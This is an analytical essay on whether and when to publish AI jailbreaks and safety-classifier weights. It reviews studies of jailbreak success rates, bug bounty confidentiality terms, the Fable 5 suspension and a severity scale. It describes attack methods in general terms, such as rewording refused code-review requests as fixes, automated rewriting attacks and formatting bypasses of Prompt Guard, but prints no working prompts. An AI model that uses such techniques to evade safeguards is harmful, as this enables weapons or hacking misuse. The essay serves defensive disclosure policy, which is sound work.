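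Some lists are too dangerous to publish while their entries still work. A list of websites that show child abuse would lead people to the images, just as a jailbreak collection gives its readers working prompts. An inspector with confidential access could check such a list for entries that don't belong on it and publish the number found. The list's holder could also release an entry after confirming that the site was permanently offline.

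## Do published jailbreaks help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a jailbreak collection probably helps attackers more than defenders while its prompts still work. Novices can copy the prompts, whereas the developer could have learned the same things from a private report. Once the developer has fixed the model, publication mainly helps outside researchers, who need real attacks to test defences against. The prompts may keep working on open-weight models indefinitely, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

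### Novices, experts and defenders

Suppose the university team from the earlier example publishes its 300 prompts today. A novice whose requests for forbidden instructions have always been refused can paste in the first prompt and perhaps get an answer. Someone who writes jailbreaks as a hobby could have got an answer without the prompts, but saves some time and picks up a few ideas. The developer's engineers can train the chatbot to refuse the prompts, but they could also do that with a private copy. An academic or a small company gets attacks that would have been hard to collect otherwise.

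Many of the people who share jailbreaks seem to be amateurs. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which had posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

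Experts can also build on published prompts. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorts existing jailbreaks by strategy, reports how 92 people of varied expertise wrote their own, and describes a prototype based on these findings that writes jailbreaks automatically.

### How long shared prompts kept working

Shen and colleagues took 55 prompts from the 11 largest families in their collection and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow. They tried these on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and counted how often it answered:

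| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

(The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because some were mild, such as requests for legal advice.)

By November, a novice who pasted in a typical public jailbreak had less success than one who asked the model directly. The model would not even add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of these prompts, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised them. But the safeguard came late, after five prompts had worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. It was also easy to evade. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate went back up from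 47.7% to 85.7%.

Some attackers thought publicity would make a prompt stop working sooner. Members of one Discord community asked each other not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and the prompts took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 less common prompts. Three still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, two of them from Discord.

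Copying old jailbreaks has become much less useful since then. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell as the models got newer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and six fixed, well-known ways of disguising them. Out of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Both studies used methods that had been public for some time, so they don't show how many days a newly posted prompt keeps working in 2026.

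### Public ideas in new combinations

Attackers can also reword an old prompt while keeping the idea behind it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote the public versions because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording.

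In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on four leading models. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
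|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), notes that anyone could find some of the building blocks of a jailbreak in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Knowing which ones to combine was much more valuable. On Grok 4.5, 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. A published collection of tested combinations would give novices that expertise, even if every building block was already public.

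These results also weaken the argument that defenders need jailbreaks to be published. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and other companies were already using defences against it. The developers of Grok and Gemini could have read about both the attacks and the defences. FAR.AI gave the affected companies its full transcripts privately and published the scores. Publishing the scores puts some pressure on the companies without giving novices a prompt to copy.

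Published methods can stay useful for longer than published prompts. Franco also tested automated attacks in which a second model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. The strongest attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5, usually within one or two rewrites. It succeeded on 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1, a later version, though Franco used a newer attacking model for that test, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, anyone who plans to release a collection when the next model comes out should check that the new model is harder to break.

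### Attackers who find their own

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, broke GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later withstood FAR.AI's toolkit. According to OpenAI's system card (its safety report for the model), quoted in *Policy Pulse*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, "often developed within hours", and some worked for long tasks that the model carried out by itself.

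Several things could explain why FAR.AI found none. The institute had privileged access before the release, so outsiders might have needed longer. OpenAI may have repaired the weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be more powerful than fixed ones.

UK AISI reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post about an automated attack on the best-defended systems, that it has jailbroken every model it has tested. The institute seems to have found these jailbreaks independently, and a public collection would add little for a team with its skills. Few criminals have such a team, but automation reduces the skill required. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) measured an automated attack that took an average of 34 seconds and about three US cents to find a working jailbreak, though the models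 of 2024 were much easier to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reports of real misuse rarely include the source of the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026; Gleave runs FAR.AI) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. The training suggests that some Boko Haram members copy what others teach them, but the instructors could have written the prompts themselves or found them on a public forum. The Russian group could also have done either. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that publication supplies dangerous people with jailbreaks, though they are good evidence that such people want them.

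### Many jailbreaks deliver less than they promise

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce a useless answer. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, therefore scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its reply is. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) summarises the StrongREJECT results as showing that only two of 38 jailbreaks had meaningful success while leaving the model reasonably capable, and that even those two made its answers somewhat worse. Both write a new prompt for each request, so a novice could not simply copy them from a list. Both still had some success against Claude models in Franco's tests two years later.

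Huang and colleagues also found that replies to jailbreak prompts often don't fully answer the harmful question. People labelled 330 replies after the researchers had removed obvious refusals, and the published scores imply that only 73, or 22%, were full answers. An automatic judge from an earlier benchmark would have counted about 305 of the 330 as successes. StrongREJECT's judge missed about three quarters of the real successes in this test, so it may also have understated how well the 38 jailbreaks work.

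A novice with an unsorted collection may spend a lot of time on prompts that produce nothing useful. A collection that records which prompts gave full, correct answers would be more dangerous than a longer one that doesn't.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but this is also becoming a weaker protection as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's models and gave them multiple-choice science questions. The jailbreaks reduced the score of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by an average of 33.1%, but reduced that of Opus 4.6, the strongest, by only 7.7% when its thinking was not limited. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a task with many steps. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers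 stop counting on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Someone who holds back a jailbreak collection for a year should test it again before release, because a prompt that got nonsense from last year's model may, if it still works, get a good answer from this year's.

### What defenders learn from examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a few jailbreaks. They used six kinds of attack and three language models, each with a classifier that screened incoming prompts. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind of attack, and another model wrote 1,000 variations for each kind. The researchers then trained the classifier on these variations and ordinary harmless prompts.

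This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of modified attacks the classifier had never seen by 93.6%. If 50 out of 100 modified attacks had worked before, about three would work afterwards. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless questions than before. Most of the benefit came from the variations. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

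The researchers wrote the modified attacks themselves, and they warn that attackers who know about the defence may be able to design attacks that evade it. The method also depends on the developer noticing a new jailbreak quickly, and blocking the next attempt would be too late if a single reply could help someone build a weapon.

The experiment supports sending jailbreaks to developers more than publishing them, since one example of each kind was enough. It also suggests that a short embargo could give a developer time to make a useful repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, however, that Google considers jailbreaks a long-term problem that needs work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Franco's results are consistent with both views, because Anthropic's models had become almost immune to fixed disguises but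 not to attacks that adapt.

Private reports help only if the recipients read them. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open-weight model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

Researchers outside the large companies depend more on public collections. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues built a jailbreak detector using harmless messages from real users and jailbreak prompts from Shen's collection and JailbreakChat, a defunct website where users had voted for the jailbreaks that worked best. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with a limit of one false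 alarm per thousand harmless messages.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector, which made the test easier than real life in an important way. They also sampled each day's JailbreakChat prompts in proportion to their votes, as if attackers copied whatever was popular. But the slow decline is encouraging for embargoes. A detector trained only on jailbreaks from nine months earlier still caught more than 94% of the current ones, so a collection published several months late can still be good training material.

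Researchers also need a common way to measure defences. JailbreakBench is an open benchmark with 100 harmful requests, a standard judge for the replies and a public store of attack prompts. Peng and colleagues used the judge to decide which attacks had succeeded, and Robey used the requests to compare attacks and defences. Neither use involved training a defence on the stored attacks. The maker of a similar benchmark could publish the requests and the judge immediately and delay only the prompts that still work.

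### Why open-weight models change the answer

A jailbreak often works on models it was not written for. Most of the prompts in Shen's collection were aimed at ChatGPT, but the most effective ones also worked 95% of the time on Vicuna and 97% on ChatGLM, both open-weight models. OpenAI's repair in November 2023 did not protect people's copies of those models. A collection can therefore still be unsafe to publish after its original target is safe.

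Small open-weight models may be the most exposed. Maple and colleagues tried widely known attacks on eight models. The attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by about 8 percentage points across all eight, but by about 21 points in the three smallest, which are the easiest for people to run on their own computers.

An old copy of a model won't become more capable, which limits the harm it can do. But the danger fades only as people stop using that copy, so an embargo of a few months makes little difference.

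However, publishing a jailbreak may add little to the danger, because people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether. If a novice can easily download a version that never refuses, jailbreaks for the ordinary version are of little use. Franco's attacking models were open-weight models whose safeguards had already been removed, and they ran on local hardware. Some models have hardly any safeguards to remove. Dolly, an early open-weight model, answered 86% of Shen's forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

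The university team could check for both possibilities when its embargo ends. Suppose the hosted chatbot now blocks all 300 prompts, but 40 of them still work on a popular open-weight model. If versions of that model without safeguards are already easy to get, or if the model can't provide very dangerous information, publishing all 300 adds little risk. Otherwise, the team could publish the other 260 and withhold the 40, perhaps permanently.

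## Who decides now when a jailbreak may be published?

The developer usually decides when the most dangerous jailbreaks may be published. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but only if the finder signs a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) have no programme for jailbreaks, so a finder has nobody to agree a publication date with. Anthropic has looser rules for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adopted them after a dispute over one such jailbreak took its newest public model offline for almost three weeks in June 2026.

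### The rules at five companies

A *bug bounty* is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a permanent private one. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000, twice the earlier reward, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety test. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA for the previous version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a participant who beat the safeguards could not even announce that the safeguards had failed.

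OpenAI also opened a public bounty for AI safety problems in March 2026, but the program excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix, but few jailbreaks have such a fix.

Anthropic's bounty program on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is open by invitation only. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. Keeping tests of an unreleased product secret makes sense, but the restrictions continue after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

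Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks, which covers Claude Fable 5, has very different rules. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other developers whose models it affects, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

| Programme | Who may report | Confidentiality agreement | When the finder may publish | Telling other affected developers |
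|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, weapons** | Invited applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Not clearly allowed |
| **Anthropic, hacking** | Anyone | No | Once both sides agree on timing | Allowed |
| **OpenAI, biological risks** | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent | Not clearly allowed |
| **Google, Meta, SpaceXAI** | No jailbreak programme | None | No agreed process | No agreed process |

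Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content, neither of which had space to explain how a jailbreak worked. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

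People who find jailbreaks outside these programmes have signed no agreement against publishing them. They may still get into legal trouble, because developers' usage rules forbid seeking harmful answers, and promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose main bounty page in May 2026 excluded jailbreaks but gave an email address for reporting them.

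Even Anthropic's more open rules for ordinary security flaws set no deadline. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but it asks them to stay silent until it confirms in writing that they can go ahead. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has the same condition, although Anthropic sets a deadline when it reports flaws in other people's software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no default date for the hacking programme either. Unless the programme has one, a researcher and the company could disagree about timing indefinitely, so it is coordinated disclosure but not an expiring embargo.

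### The Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive security work. Both used the same model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

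Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around them. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded the company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review the report. According to her account, which Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems. Some of it was open-source code with publicly known flaws, and some was new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

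The Trump administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries (CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken it). On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak was enough to have it recalled.

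Moussouris thought the model was working as intended and its safeguards had not been bypassed, since defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She also argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls.

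Anthropic took a position between the two. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. In one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and several could find the same flaws.

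The technique fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, because the safeguards blocked a request and then allowed it when it was reworded. The disagreement was about whether the technique gave anyone a dangerous ability. The evidence suggests it did not, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose, Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her. The flaws were also fairly simple, and some were already public, so the comparison with weaker models doesn't show what the same wording could have got from Fable 5 on harder code.

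Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in the report in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The press had printed the jailbreak's wording by 15 June, two weeks before Anthropic announced the repair. Publication should normally follow the repair, but nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime. Publication let outside experts judge the government's decision. They could not have judged it so openly if the jailbreak had produced weapon designs.

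Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms of Anthropic's hacking programme are looser than those of the weapons bounty because of outside pressure, not because hacking is less dangerous. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the programme when it restored access. Another, more ordinary explanation is that defenders can use a report about hacking to repair software, whereas a report about a chemical weapon gives the public very little to repair.

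### A severity score that changes with time

The episode showed that developers and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores on four axes:

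| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| **Breadth** | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works for |
| **Ease of weaponization** | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

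If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise, for example if the developer cannot quickly repair the weakness.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have scored well above zero, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

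Publication affects the last axis, discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe on this scale, unless its capability gain has already fallen to zero.

The draft does not set publication dates, but it suggests that an embargo could end once widely available tools can do everything the jailbreak makes possible. A holder could also score a jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public. The gap between the scores roughly measures the extra harm from publishing (*h* in the simple model above). If both scores give the same level, the holder has little reason to wait.

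This rule would need a publication deadline as well, because other tools might take years to catch up, or never catch up. In the Log4Shell example, they caught up partly because the flaw became public and people wrote scanners for it. The holder would also have to rescore the jailbreak for each new, more capable model.

Another problem is that a confidential jailbreak gets a lower score than a public one, so the developer may treat it as less urgent even if the finder plans to publish it in 60 days. It would be safer to score any jailbreak with a publication date as if it were already public.

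The scale should not be copied for weapons without changes. It measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so one badly protected model lowers the score of every similar jailbreak of other models. For hacking this is fairly reasonable, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix security flaws. But instructions for a biological weapon would still be dangerous if five chatbots gave them out, and each developer could claim that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing.

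### The case against endless confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder who publishes too early could help someone do serious harm, but they object to confidentiality agreements that outlast the danger. Researchers who sign cannot tell governments or the public how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the agreement with the first company may also stop the finder from warning the others. Traditional embargoes on software flaws allowed such private warnings.

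They also argue that strict terms drive people away. Moussouris asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings, and one who was interested in this kind of work thought the NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, and OpenAI still requires the NDA. But many jailbreakers post their work on X, and the NDA was supposed to prevent testers from publishing working jailbreaks.

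A third complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to call a successful attack minor. It may also prefer not to acknowledge the report, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start by changing their NDAs. Someone who finds a jailbreak would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms after the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would make developers more accountable, but academics who need real attacks to train a defence would still have to get them some other way.

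In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports by a standard that all the major developers had helped write. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers contributed to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

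The clearinghouse's main attraction is that no single developer could suppress a finding. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long the embargo should last, beyond "reasonable time to fix", or what should happen if a developer claims after six months that it is still working on a fix. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, so a thief would have good reason to break into it. And it would depend on the developers for funding, which could make it reluctant to publish embarrassing figures on time.

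### Why developers prefer secrecy

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programmes because it regards them as a long-term problem. OpenAI requires a discrete fix in its public bounty, apparently for a similar reason. If repairs take years, most attacks published under a 90-day deadline would still work. That is a fair argument against a short automatic deadline but a weak one against accepting reports, because the developer needs to know about a jailbreak however long the repair will take. Repairs can also be faster, and Anthropic had a classifier for the Amazon technique in less than three weeks.

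Anthropic gives a more direct reason for caution. It expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, and wants itself and its partners to find and fix the major ones before criminals can use them. This justifies keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed. The best argument for keeping it secret afterwards is that a reworded version may still work, on the same model or on another company's. That would justify withholding the exact prompt of a weapons jailbreak long after the fix, but not forbidding the finder to reveal that the jailbreak existed and took four months to fix.

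Developers might also want to control who hears about a jailbreak, and how severe it sounds, for commercial reasons. Anthropic said the Amazon report concerned routine defensive work, but the report still left the company unable to offer Fable 5 to its customers for 19 days. The episode could also persuade developers to accept outside grading, because the government might have been more convinced by an independent body that had rated the technique as minor than it was by Anthropic.

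### Telling other developers without telling the public

A developer can warn its rivals about a jailbreak without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it routinely and disclose how much they use it. Sharing warnings this way could protect customers of several companies at once, but the developers would decide what to share, and a researcher bound by an NDA could not tell whether anyone had received the warning.

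Governments may also hear from developers first. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test its new safeguards. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's changes to NDAs would let whoever finds a jailbreak tell officials directly, which matters most when the finder and the company disagree about how serious it is.

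FLARE-AI lets outsiders report AI flaws without going to the developer first. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released this open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process for coordinating repairs, so finders don't have to wait for someone to build a new clearinghouse. The project is at an early stage, and CERT/CC can pass on a report but cannot make a developer act on it. A company that ignores a researcher's email could ignore CERT/CC too, although CERT/CC has published warnings about unrepaired software for decades.

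## What does publishing a safety classifier give away?

The weights are the part of a safety classifier most useful to attackers, because anyone who has them can test as many wordings as they like without being noticed. The weights also let outsiders measure mistakes that the maker has missed or played down, such as wrongful blocks in some languages. A company could try to keep this benefit and avoid the danger by publishing only retired versions. It is unclear how safe that is, because nobody seems to have measured how often attacks on an old safety classifier for language models work on its successor.

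### The parts of a classifier

The company with the chemistry tutor would first write a policy, perhaps two pages long, that forbids help with poisoning but allows questions about how poisons work. Its staff would label thousands of example messages according to the policy. The company would then train the classifier on those examples to produce its weights, set the threshold, and decide where to place the classifier, for example before or after the chatbot.

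| Part | What an attacker learns | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Written policy** | Which topics to disguise | What counts as a mistake |
| **Training data** | Which languages and topics have few examples | The same gaps, and any wrong labels |
| **Weights** | Which exact wordings get a low score | Error rates for any language, group or topic |
| **Threshold** | How low a score has to be | How often the classifier blocks harmless messages in practice |
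| **Place in the system** | Which other barriers remain | Whether a missed message is likely to do harm |

Without a classifier's policy, it is hard to tell whether an unexpected label is a mistake or reflects a different definition of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier from the company Astroware, reviews 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with public benchmarks. Astroware decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. One benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Astroware was judging its own classifier, but outsiders who can read its policy can dispute its decisions.

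The training data can show where a classifier is likely to be weak. Qwen (2025), the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that its Qwen3Guard classifier supports 119 languages and dialects. However, 27% of its 1.19 million training examples are in Chinese and 22% are in English, while all but 13 of the languages together make up less than 6%.

Auditors need the threshold because the same score can mean different things in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested an open toxicity classifier on harmless messages that resembled hate speech. The default threshold was 0.5 for both French and Portuguese, but the typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

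Even a description of the system can help both attackers and auditors. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in areas such as biology, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant messages and a slower model then reviews them. Attackers can infer that a message the small classifiers miss may never reach the slower model, and auditors can infer that these misses are the ones to worry about.

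### Why weights matter most

Attackers with their own copy of the classifier avoid the logging, limits and bans of a hosted service. They can also use the weights to calculate which small changes to an input would lower its score, instead of guessing.

Access to a classifier's weights can make it much easier to fool. Google's Magika, for example, identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner, and Google had published the same weights that Gmail was using. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing just 13 bytes of a malicious file. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that such a file could get past Gmail's whole malware detection system.

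Google then deployed a hardened version. The researchers had designed it assuming that the defender could keep a few details secret. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes would fool it only 20% of the time. Publication made the attack easier, but it also let researchers find the weakness and help fix it. The fix protected Gmail's users because Google could update its own servers.

Nasr and colleagues also note that very few real attackers are known to have used this kind of calculation, probably because easier methods usually work. Publishing a classifier's weights may therefore matter most when the classifier already stops those easier methods.

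Outsiders can partly copy a classifier even when the company hosts it instead of publishing it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes filters trained to imitate those of ChatGPT and two other systems. They predicted the originals' decisions well, even on a kind of attack absent from their training. But to train such a copy, an attacker has to collect answers from the live service, where the company has a chance to notice.

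### NeuralHash, 2021

In early August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child abuse. It would use NeuralHash, a program that turns a picture into a short code. Unlike an ordinary hash, this code is meant to stay the same for near-copies of the picture.

Apple had not published the program, but it was already on people's phones. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that a developer had found it in iOS 14.3, an existing version of the iPhone's software. On 18 August the developer posted details of a working copy, and within hours someone else claimed to have made a *collision*, two different pictures with the same code, according to a Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). A day after the news broke, Roboflow, a computer-vision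 company, had found two pairs of real, unaltered pictures online that collided.

Collisions were worrying because someone could send a victim innocent-looking pictures that the system would mistake for abuse images. Apple replied that the extracted program was not the final version. It would also take 30 matches to trigger a review, 9to5Mac reported, and a second, secret program on Apple's servers would check the matches before a person looked at them. Educated Guesswork's blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) complained that Apple had never seemed to consider how attackers would treat the system as a whole.

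Apple withdrew the plan after broader criticism over privacy and security, and announced its cancellation in December 2022. NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, which made a later audit possible. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the program from an iPhone and ran it on photographs of celebrities. They found collisions between different-looking faces after about 65,000 calculations. If the codes were evenly spread, the first collision should have taken about 280 trillion. Apple reproduced all of their results.

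Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also used leaked code to test PhotoDNA, a similar Microsoft program whose workings the company has never disclosed. An EU report had put its rate of false matches at no more than one in 50 billion. Across the two programs, they found rates from 0.1% to more than 10%, depending on the kind and number of pictures. The programs also failed to match at least 20% of pictures that looked alike. These results for celebrities' faces may not hold for abuse images. But without the extracted and leaked copies, the public would have had little more than the makers' own figures.

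### Prompt Guard, 2024

Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta released for free to help developers detect jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text for a model to read. It accompanied the Llama 3.1 model family, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, according to the licence on the classifier's download page, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*. Six days later, the security company Robust Intelligence described a simple way to bypass it in *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024). The method, a formatting change, worked 99.8% of the time, according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, and the researchers had told Meta about it only the week before.

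Mindgard, another security company, gave even less notice, two days compared with the 90 that software vendors often get. Its *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) lists 11 March 2025 as the date it told Meta about further ways to evade the classifier and 13 March as the publication date.

Robust Intelligence's bypass was so simple that somebody would probably have found it even if the classifier had only been available as a hosted service. The case is therefore better evidence that outsiders quickly inspect a free classifier than that they need its weights to bypass it.

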